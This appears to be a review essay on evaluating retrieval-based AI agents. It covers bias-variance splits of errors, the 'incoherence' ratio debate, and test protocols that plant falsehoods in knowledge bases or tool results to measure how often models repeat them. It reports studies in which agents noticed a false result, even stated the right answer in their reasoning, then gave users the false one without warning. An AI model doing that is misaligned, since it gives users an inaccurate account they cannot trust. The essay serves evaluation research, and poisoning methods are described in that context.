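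Corrected estimates can be negative when the true bias is small. It is best to keep them negative until after averaging over the questions, because setting each to zero would push the average up again. Potash (2026) handled this correctly in *Latent Coherence*, a study of whether models' probability judgments are consistent with one another. Seven models estimated the probability of an event, and separately estimated other probabilities from which it could be calculated. Potash measured the gap between the direct and calculated figures under three wordings, then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings from the squared average gap.

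Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, and varied by similar amounts between wordings. But the part of the gap that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, repeated questions would help GLM much more than Gemini. The gap is between a model's own answers, and Potash measured their accuracy separately.

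Domingos's bias has no such simple correction, because the most common answer isn't an average. If an agent is right in 60% of runs on a two-choice question, the majority answer will be wrong 32% of the time with five runs and 15% of the time with 25. When an agent's answers are split almost evenly, a tester needs many runs to tell which one is most common. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the true answer will be counted as biased, however many runs the tester does.

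### The ratio of variance to error

The split has become prominent in AI safety research. Hägele, Gema and colleagues used it in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system that pursues a wrong goal would make consistent errors, which are mostly bias, while an erratic system's errors would be mostly variance. The paper's measure of this balance, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when all errors are consistent and 1 when all are inconsistent.

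Their main version applies to multiple-choice questions and uses probabilities. Each run assigns a probability to every option, and its error (the cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. To find the centre of the runs, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescale the results to add up to 1. They then use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

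average error = KL(truth, centre) + average KL(centre, run)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. They also calculated the ratio from squared differences between probabilities, known as the Brier score, with similar results. They didn't calculate it for Domingos's version. In that version, variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others, so the average bias and average variance over a question set don't add up to the error.

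The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs checked by automated tests (SWE-bench), questions about safety-related behaviour, and a synthetic task in which small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set.

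To check that 30 samples were enough, they drew repeatedly from 100 answers by o3-mini to each science question. The average bias and variance over all questions settled at around 30 samples, though the values for individual questions didn't necessarily settle by then. They say they know of no unbiased estimators for their measures. For the Brier version, subtracting variance/K would give an unbiased estimate if the runs were independent, but runs that share a set of worked examples are not. At 30 samples the correction would be small anyway.

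The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. For larger Qwen3 models, that share was lower on easy questions and tended to be higher on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test with 320 o4-mini answers per question, averaging groups of up to 32 answers reduced the variance in proportion to the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. None of the tasks involved a knowledge base, so Hägele and colleagues did not test whether adding one changes bias, variance or the ratio between them.

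Bias also requires a target answer. For some of the safety questions, Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. That left no reference answer, so they reported only how much the replies varied. The same applies to an agent that drafts advice or summaries from a knowledge base. Without a target answer, its bias is undefined, and a tester can measure only its variance.

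That variance may be harmless. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a model can give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between the lives of people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. If asked when a company started, an agent that uses a knowledge base might alternate between the year the company was founded and the year it opened its first shop, both of which are correct according to the documents.

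Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to have one reading and a clear or high-stakes answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the replies into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The method uses no answer key, so a falsehood repeated 20 times would count as a single position.

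Their objection to the ratio itself is in an appendix. In the tests that compared model sizes, each run chose a single option, so it assigned a probability of 1 to that option and 0 to the rest. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the software replaced each 0 with a tiny number, 10⁻¹². If eight runs choose A and one chooses B, the geometric mean for A is then about two billion times the one for B, and the centre is almost entirely on A. When the most common answer is right, the bias therefore nearly vanishes. Writing g for the share of runs that give the right answer, m for the share that give the most common answer, and L for a constant of about 27.6, they derive these approximations:

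error ≈ (1 − g)L

bias ≈ (m − g)L

variance ≈ (1 − m)L

The ratio is then (1 − m)/(1 − g), the number of runs that differ from the usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. When the usual answer is right, m equals g and the ratio is about 1. Graham and colleagues illustrate this by scoring invented sets of nine votes with the original software.

| How the nine runs voted | Ratio |
|---|---|
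| Eight for the right answer, one for a wrong one | 1.000 |
| Four for the right answer, three for one wrong answer and two for another | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the three options | 0.940 |
| One for the right answer, eight for the same wrong one | 0.125 |

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, above one that answers at random. The arithmetic is correct, since all of that model's errors are departures from a right answer and a vote across its answers would remove them. But the ratio doesn't measure how erratic the model is. The essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly argues that the word "incoherence" is misleading because readers will take it in its ordinary sense.

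The problem also arises without the geometric mean. With Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions, the ratio on a single two-choice question is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which equals p, the share of runs that are right. More accurate agents will therefore tend to have higher ratios here too.

Graham and colleagues argue that this could by itself explain why larger models scored higher on hard questions, since larger models make fewer consistent errors. They reanalysed the same data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. Their formulas don't cover the tests in which models stated a probability for each option, although Hägele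 and colleagues report similar results on those tests. Hägele and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

The objection is convincing about the ratio, but three of the four alternative measures don't use the answer key. The knowledge-grounded agent that is always wrong on 30 questions would get a perfect score on those three, so a tester who wants to know what effect a knowledge base has had still needs to measure bias.

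The ratio can also mislead in a test of a knowledge base. Suppose an agent is always right on 60 questions, always wrong on 30 because of mistakes in its documents, and right in 90% of runs on the remaining 10. Its error is 31% and its variance is 1%, so the ratio is about 0.03. If someone corrects the documents, the 30 consistent errors disappear and nothing else changes. The error falls to 1%, the variance stays at 1%, and the ratio rises to 1.

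Two knowledge bases can also produce the same ratio with opposite effects on accuracy. These figures are invented and use Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge base A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge base B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Knowledge base A made the answers steadier and cut the error by a third, while knowledge base B doubled the squared bias and raised the error by a third. The two would look equal in a report that gave only the ratio of squared bias to variance, so testers should also publish the level of each. Even the levels don't explain why B increased the bias. Its documents might contain false statements, or the search might return true statements about the wrong subject.

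## The view that known falsehoods must be planted in the knowledge base

Splitting error into bias and variance shows how much of it is systematic, but not what causes it. Suppose a document in the knowledge base gives 1950 as the year a bridge opened, and an agent answers 1950 in all ten runs. The agent may have copied the year from the document or recalled it from training. A tester can find out by changing the year in the document to 1962. If the agent now answers 1962 in all ten runs, it was repeating the document, and it would have been just as consistent if the document had been wrong. If it still answers 1950, the year came from training.

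Supporters of this view want testers to put false statements into a copy of the knowledge base, keep a record of them, and count how often they turn up in the answers. The aim is to measure how often an agent passes on an ordinary error. Security researchers also plant falsehoods, but they do it to see whether an attacker could control an agent.

### Why the output doesn't reveal the source

An agent's citations don't reliably show where its answer came from. As Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct even though the document had no effect on the answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, so the researchers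 looked inside the model for the components that influence its citations. Most people testing a commercial model can't inspect its components, but they can edit the documents it uses.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that adding a few words to a document can make a model cite it in place of another. They asked a Qwen model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input. The same kind of edit moved 9–15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions.

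A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable guide either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) falsified agents' search and calculation results. Some agents questioned a false result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but then gave the user the false one. They rarely warned the user of the conflict.

### The protocol

No single study follows all of these steps, but together the studies suggest the following protocol.

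1. Choose questions whose answers someone has verified outside the knowledge base.
2. Ask each question closed-book several times and record the answers.
3. Write two edited versions of the passage that answers each question, one with a plausible false answer and one with a harmless edit of the same length.
4. Run the agent several times on each version, with the same settings and over the same period.
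5. Sort the answers into true, planted, other wrong and declined.
6. Take the rate at which the planted answer appears with the false version, and subtract the rate at which it appears with the harmless one.

The result is the inheritance rate, which measures how often the agent gives a false answer because the tester planted it.

Planted statements have to be false, and proving that they are takes work. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search repeatedly and then write long reports. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and checked every one against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature. They did not treat a conclusion as proven false just because a web search found no support for it.

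The planted passage also has to support the false answer. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write more than 10,000 misleading passages for three sets of questions. Two other models checked whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 27% of the passages for one question set and 37% for another met both conditions. On the questions with two possible answers, passages that passed the check lowered accuracy three to seven times as much as those that failed. A low inheritance rate can therefore mean that the planted passages were weak, rather than that the agent is good at rejecting falsehoods.

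The harmless edit checks whether adding or changing any text disturbs an agent. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a false passage about the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and question set. Filler of the same length, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, or a false passage written for another question nearly always changed accuracy by 6 points or less. The exception was a 19-point drop in one model on moral questions.

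Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent repeated a falsehood, declined to answer or made some other mistake. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, recorded these outcomes separately. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. It abstained in all 36 trials where no message named the item, but when a tool returned a record with a wrong code for the item, it gave that code in 14 of 24 trials. Reports are harder to sort than codes because a report can mention a falsehood in order to reject it. Zhu and colleagues counted only reports that presented the false conclusion as a finding.

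When Bronder repeated the wrong-code trials four days later, the model gave the planted code in only 7 of 24. With so few trials the drop may be chance, and two tests that Bronder chose afterwards gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.02. But if a tester had run the harmless version on the first day and the false version on the last, any change in the model between those days would have affected the inheritance rate. The choice of planted answer may matter too. In the first set of trials, the model repeated the code SABLE eight times out of eight, ORCHID four times and AMBER twice, so it's safer to vary which false answer goes with which question.

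Khan and Bhuyan's study shows how a drop in citations can look like a very strong effect without the subtraction. In one version of their test, they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence, and counted how often the passage still appeared among its citations. Because they had selected the passage for already being cited, its citation rate before planting was 100%. Afterward the rate was 79–90%, so the effect after subtraction was between −10 and −21 points.

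How often an agent gives a false answer that nobody planted depends on the falsehood. Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions were so specific that no report endorsed one when nothing had been planted. With one false document planted, an average of 54.7% of reports did. But a model may have learned an outdated fact or a common misconception in training. Yang, Song and colleagues planted, among other falsehoods, the claim that Olaf Scholz is still the German chancellor. A model whose training data ended before he left office might give that answer whatever its documents contain.

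### 200 planted falsehoods

Suppose a tester plants one falsehood for each of 200 questions and runs the agent once per question. The search returns the planted passage for 160 questions. The agent gives the planted answer on 120 of those and on none of the other 40 questions. It therefore repeats 60% of the falsehoods overall (120 of 200) and 75% of those it retrieved (120 of 160). With the harmless versions in place, it gives the same false answers on eight of the 200 questions, or 4%. The inheritance rate is 60 − 4 = 56 percentage points.

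The end-to-end figure measures what users would experience, while the figure for retrieved passages measures how the model treats a falsehood once it has read one. Zhu and colleagues reported both for WebThinker, an open-source research agent that can run on different models. With Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved a false document on 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those, or 55% overall. With Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved a false document on 98% of tasks but adopted its conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% overall. The totals are close, but much of the first system's apparent resistance comes from its search missing the false documents, so a change to the search could remove that protection.

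The example used one run per question, so it can't show whether the agent repeats the same falsehoods each time. With ten runs per question, a rate of 60% could mean the agent repeats every falsehood in six runs out of ten, or repeats 120 of the 200 in every run and the other 80 in none. In the table, the agent gives the true answer whenever it doesn't give the planted one. The table's squared bias and variance follow Kohavi and Wolpert's definitions.

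| | Every falsehood, six runs in ten | 120 falsehoods, every run |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers in 2,000 runs | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Pairs of runs that disagree, per question | 24 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Squared bias | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Questions where the planted answer wins a vote | 200 | 120 |

The first pattern could arise if the agent writes a new query in each run and finds the planted passage in only some runs. Someone who asks twice then has a roughly even chance of seeing two different answers. In the second pattern, asking again never reveals the error. Voting doesn't help with the second pattern and makes the first much worse, because the planted answer wins six to four on all 200 questions. A tester who runs each question only once can't tell the two patterns apart, and so can't say whether the knowledge base has made the agent's errors consistent.

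### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is an early test of this kind on modern models, with more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models each question first without any reference material, and then with a document that contained the answer. They edited the answer in the document by different amounts, multiplying most numbers by between 0.1 and 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with anything from a similar real name to an absurd one ("Bob Green" became "Blob Lawnface").

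The first three columns of figures cover cases where the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Gave the document's false answer | Gave another answer | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
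| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Llama 3 repeated fewer planted falsehoods than GPT-4o but was also less likely to keep its right answer, because it often gave an answer that was neither its original one nor the document's. A tester who counted only repeated falsehoods would have ranked it above GPT-4o.

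The last column matters because a model could avoid every planted falsehood by ignoring all its documents, including the correct ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones nearly twice as often as Claude Opus did. So a model can resist falsehoods without rejecting good information.

Models were less likely to repeat a document's answer when it was far from their own. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed documents more often when they were less confident in their own answers. Adding four more documents on similar subjects lowered the rate at which GPT-4o repeated the false answer from 58% to 38%. The rate of repeating falsehoods therefore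 depends on the falsehoods chosen and the other documents the agent reads, as well as on the model.

The ClashEval models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. Yang, Song and colleagues let 14 models write their own web searches for 418 questions, and replaced the right answer in the results with a similar wrong one. When the false answer appeared in the results, the models gave it 68% of the time on average. They gave it 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly in at least two of three closed-book runs. All 14 had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results.

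A smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave rates of about half overall and 33–40% on questions the models had answered correctly without searching. These rates have no background rate subtracted. The 33–40% figures are more informative, because a wrong answer to a question the model could already answer is less likely to have come from its own outdated knowledge.

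### RAGStress

ClashEval gave each model its document. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) planted errors throughout a searchable knowledge base in *RAGSTRESS*, the largest of these tests. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which cover 57 subjects, into short reference articles that name the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, one for each combination of four kinds of error and three severities (subtle, moderate and obvious). With the clean originals, this made 182,546 documents.

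The four kinds of error differ in what they leave intact. Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Contradiction keeps the correct option but adds a statement that another option is right. A numeric typo changes a figure in the correct answer but keeps its option letter. Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences.

All the documents went into one index, and a filter restricted each search to one kind and severity of error. The search method and index therefore stayed the same while the searchable documents changed. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions (closed-book, clean documents, everything mixed together, and the 12 corrupted sets), for a total of 52,500 answers. For the corrupted sets, the accuracy figures below are averages over the three severities.

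| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
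| All documents mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

All five models scored above 98% with clean documents. With factually corrupted documents, they all scored lower than they did closed-book, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen3-32B fell from 83% closed-book to about 30%, so it must have given up a right answer on more than half the questions. Opus 4.6 fell only from 79% to about 75%.

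Closed-book accuracy did not predict these losses well. Qwen3-32B was 4.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.6 without documents but about 45 points less accurate with false ones. Sonnet 4 had the best closed-book score but lost over 34 points. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the false documents, which may have affected how the two Claude models responded. Still, a tester can't assume that a model that knows the answers will reject documents that contradict them.

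Numeric typos and relevance poisoning lowered scores only slightly, perhaps because, as Yang, Ma and Du suggest, off-topic content is easier to discard than fluent misinformation. But documents of both kinds still name the correct option, so a model that just copied that option's letter would have scored full marks. The high scores in those two rows therefore don't show that the models can resist a falsehood.

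The severity of factual corruption made little difference, with each model's scores at the three levels within about four points of one another. With contradictions, Sonnet 4 scored 56% when they were subtle, 41% when they were moderate and 56% when they were obvious, and three other models also did worst with moderate ones. Models may discount a blatant contradiction and overlook a hesitant one. However, the severity levels came from instructions to Claude 3 Haiku, and nobody checked whether people would rank the documents the same way.

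The models did much better when clean and corrupted documents were available together, even though about 79% of the documents they retrieved were corrupted. Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 scored over 90%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 points higher than it did closed-book. Yang, Ma and Du conclude that models partly recover when they can still find clean evidence, and that a score on a mixed knowledge base shouldn't be treated as a worst-case score.

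The mixture was also less false than the 79% suggests. Of the 13 documents about each question, seven name only the correct option: the clean one, the three with numeric typos and the three with off-topic text. Three more contain both the correct option and a wrong one, and only three are simply false. An agent that followed the majority of its documents would often have been right. The comparison with factual corruption therefore shows more about what happens when falsehoods are outnumbered than about how models respond when true and false documents are equally common.

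RAGStress took one answer per question in each condition, so it provides evidence about inheritance but not variance. Qwen3-32B's 30% could come from questions it always gets right or from questions it gets right only sometimes. The evidence about inheritance is also indirect, because the scoring recorded whether an answer matched the MMLU key, not whether a wrong answer was the planted one. Most of the extra errors under factual corruption probably were the planted answer, but counting how often each model chose the planted letter, with and without the false document, would have shown whether this was so.

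### Keeping only what the model already knows

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, attributed errors differently. A model that gets a question wrong with a document might have got it wrong anyway, so Yigit-Sert kept only the questions that the model had already answered correctly closed-book. The override rate is how many of those answers became wrong once the model had documents.

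The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each question then came with three passages, either Wikipedia extracts or false explanations written by Llama.

| Passages | Override rate, GPT-4o | Override rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
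| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The override rate mostly rose with the number of false passages, and the wrong answers also became more assertive. Llama's slight fall in the last row is a difference of one question. But both models lost around 40% of their right answers even with clean passages. After subtracting that background, the effect is 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, compared with raw rates of over 56%.

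Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages may have been incomplete or irrelevant, since a search program chose them and nobody checked each one. The filter may also have contributed. The earlier closed-book agent is right in seven runs out of ten. If a tester asks it each question once and keeps the ones it gets right, it will get 30% of those wrong on a second attempt, even without any documents. Those errors would count as overrides. Yigit-Sert used a low temperature, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A tester can correct for it by asking the selected questions closed-book again and using the new answers as the baseline.

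An override is any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the false passages, so it isn't necessarily an inherited falsehood. The two models' rates also come from different questions, because each model had its own list of right answers.

The filter's biggest drawback is that it removes the questions on which a model most needs a knowledge base (26 for GPT-4o and 51 for Llama). Falsehoods probably do more damage on these questions, since ClashEval's models followed documents more readily when they were unsure. A tester who subtracts a background rate can keep them, because a model that doesn't know an answer will seldom produce the specific false one by chance. But the results for these questions should be reported separately from the rest, because an agent is meant to rely on documents about unfamiliar things, while repeating a document that contradicts a known fact is a failure of judgement.

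Predicting how many errors users will see requires knowing how many false statements the real knowledge base contains, as well as the inheritance rate. At a rate of 56 points, if 1% of the passages that answer users' questions were false, the agent would inherit about six wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If 20% were false, it would inherit about 112. Both figures assume that agents repeat real errors as often as planted ones, which critics of planting dispute.

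## The view that naturally occurring errors are the better test

A tester who plants falsehoods chooses their content, their wording and the documents they go in. Errors in a real knowledge base arise in other ways, such as when a policy changes and nobody updates the page, or when a writer misreads a source. Critics of planting argue that agents may find invented errors easier or harder to resist than naturally occurring ones, which would make the inheritance rate a poor guide to what users will experience. They prefer to test agents on mistakes that already exist, particularly outdated facts.

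### How invented errors differ from real ones

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared two widely used sets of synthetic passages with web pages that search engines returned for 1,329 fact-checked claims. About half of the real passages took no clear position on the claim or gave too little information to settle it, whereas the synthetic ones always settled it. In one synthetic set, built by filling in templates, 97% of the passages supporting a claim contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B had answered without them, compared with 58% of the real supporting passages. Supporting passages also changed the models' answers more when they were synthetic than when they were real. The study tested only two small models, so the differences between synthetic and real passages may not be the same for current models.

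Synthetic text can also make models look more stubborn than they are. An earlier study by Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, for example putting the fashion designer Mary Quant in Saint Peter's place at the gates of heaven. Models kept their own answer in up to 75% of cases on one question set. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead used unedited passages that contradicted a model's wrong answer. Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases. But the two studies tested different models, and the unedited passages were true. The later result therefore shows that models accept real corrections, but they may not accept real errors as readily.

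Critics also object that one model usually writes all the falsehoods in a test. Claude 3 Haiku wrote every corrupted article in RAGStress, and in *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of knowledge bases in several languages, GPT-5.6-Terra inserted all the conflicting facts. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes fixed prompts for generating outdated documents. Each prompt includes two stock phrases from a short list and an instruction to avoid words such as "previously", so the date is the only sign of age. Documents made this way may share a style that makes some models less likely to accept them and others more likely. Real pages have many authors and often contain other clues to their age.

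In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested real and planted errors in one experiment. They gave three models 144 questions about recent facts, along with the pages needed to answer them, and then added other pages. Some were real pages that were outdated or about a slightly different question, such as a US record instead of a world record. The planted pages were either old pages with a false new date or copies of the correct page in which a language model had changed names. The table gives accuracy for each mixture.

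| Pages added to the correct ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Real, outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Real, outdated or off-target | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Real and planted, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| Real and planted, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Planted pages did much more damage than real ones. The number and length of the added pages stayed roughly the same, so the difference came from the kind of page. However, Hu and colleagues designed the planted pages to be difficult, and an ordinary mistake might do less damage. They also gave the planted pages suspicious-looking source names. Swapping these names with those on the correct pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. A planted error's effect can therefore depend heavily on the source a tester attributes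 it to.

In these studies, invented text made models look too stubborn or too gullible depending on the design, so a tester can't simply adjust an inheritance rate up or down to get the rate for real errors.

### Seeded faults in software

Software testers faced this problem in the 1970s, when some of them began adding known bugs to programs to estimate how many real ones remained. The method is called fault seeding or bebugging. Gerald Weinberg, whose 1970 book introduced the second name, had meant it as a way to train and motivate programmers, but it also gives a simple estimate:

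estimated real faults = real faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

Suppose someone plants 100 bugs, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 real ones. If they also found 80% of the real bugs, the program had 50 real bugs, and 10 remain. This estimate assumes that real and planted bugs are equally easy to find. If the real ones are subtler and the testers found only 40% of them, the program had 100 real bugs, and 60 remain.

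The same arithmetic works for a knowledge base. Suppose an agent repeats 120 of 200 planted falsehoods, or 60%, and reviewers also find 30 wrong answers that it copied from real errors. If the agent repeats real errors at the same rate, there are 50 of them in the passages that answer the test questions. There would be 100 if the rate for real errors were 30%, and about 33 if it were 90%. The test doesn't show which rate is right. Testers can make the assumption of equal rates more plausible by restoring mistakes that someone has corrected in the knowledge base, instead of inventing new ones.

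Supporters of planting errors reply that only planted errors have a known cause and can be counted exactly. When an agent repeats a real error, it may have learned it in training from the same public source that misled the knowledge base's writers. A year that a tester made up yesterday can't have come from training, although the model might still guess it. The number of real errors is unknown, because the maintainers would have fixed the ones they knew about. Real passages also differ in length, tone, source and date all at once, and Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations between such features and models' use of a passage don't establish causes.

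Outdated facts partly meet this objection. The errors are real, but a record of the change gives the tester the old answer, the new answer and a date.

### Building a time-shifted question set

The tester fixes the date of the knowledge base, for example by freezing a copy on 1 March 2025. The tester then uses official announcements, or compares versions of a reference work, to find facts that changed after that date. For each fact, the tester records the old answer, the new answer, the date of the change and a source outside the knowledge base.

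The tester then needs to pair each changed fact with a similar one that stayed the same. If one city replaced its mayor in June 2025, the tester might pair it with a city of similar size whose mayor stayed in office. Suppose the agent names the right mayor for 95% of the unchanged cities but only 20% of the changed ones. It can clearly search and read, so the gap comes from the change. An agent that did badly on both would have some other problem.

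Without matching, the questions about changed facts might be harder. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) compared 12 models' closed-book answers about medical advice that had changed years ago with their answers about recent changes. GPT-4o scored 100% on the older changes and 76% on the recent ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 87%. The two sets had different questions, and the researchers note that some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. DynamicQA, a dataset used in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), separates facts that change from facts that don't, but matching also requires the facts to be of the same kind.

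Every answer in the key needs a date, because "Who is the mayor?" can have a different right answer in May and July. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives each question a reference date so that "this year" has a definite meaning. Undated keys soon become outdated, and an agent that finds the new answer is then marked wrong. When Hu and colleagues checked the answer keys they had taken from existing question sets, 76% of the mistakes they found were answers that had since changed. In another 10%, the cited page no longer supported the answer.

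Finally, the tester runs the agent several times on each question and sorts the answers into old, new and other. If all ten answers to a question are old, the agent is making a consistent error. A split of six old and four new suggests that the agent sometimes finds a different document or relies on what it learned in training. Other answers also count as errors, but staleness alone doesn't explain them. The unchanged questions need the same number of runs, because an agent that has become steadier on both kinds of question but more accurate on only one may just be repeating its documents.

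### Why the training cutoff matters

A model's training cutoff is the date of its most recent training data. What we can learn from an old answer depends on whether the cutoff falls before or after the change, and before or after the knowledge base's date.

| When the fact changed | Answer in the knowledge base | Answers available in training | An old answer points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge base's date, before the cutoff | Old | Old and new | The knowledge base |
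| After both dates | Old | Old | Either |
| After the cutoff, before the knowledge base's date | New | Old | Training |

If the knowledge base dates from March 2025 and the model's training cutoff is March 2026, the mayor who took office in June 2025 falls in the first row. The new name could have been in the training data, so if the agent gives the old one, it probably took it from the document. If the mayor changed in June 2026, both the document and the training data have the old name, and the answer alone can't show which one the agent used, no matter how many times the test is run.

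The first row is only a presumption, because a model may not have learned everything that happened before its cutoff. As Ahmed and colleagues note, a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one, and the developers of Qwen2.5 and MedGemma haven't published exact dates. Closed-book runs can check the presumption. If the model gives the new name every time in those runs and the old name every time with documents, the documents caused the error. Ahmed and colleagues use a version of this rule, counting an error only when the model had answered correctly without retrieval.

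*Where's Waldo?* uses the opposite filter, keeping only questions dated after a model's cutoff that the model also answers incorrectly without documents. This leaves 23.8% of them on average. The filter suits a study of which document a model follows, because the model is unlikely to have learned the answer already. In a time-shifted question set, the filter would keep many questions for which nobody can trace an old answer. A tester could trace those by planting a third name, but that would mean returning to invented errors.

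### HoH

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) automated the search for changed facts. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, using an algorithm that programmers use to compare versions of code. Most edits to an article don't change a fact, so the team filtered out obvious cases with rules and trained a small language model to judge the rest, which it did with 96.8% accuracy. Another model then wrote a question for each changed fact, with the current and outdated answers. The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine covering 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the articles.

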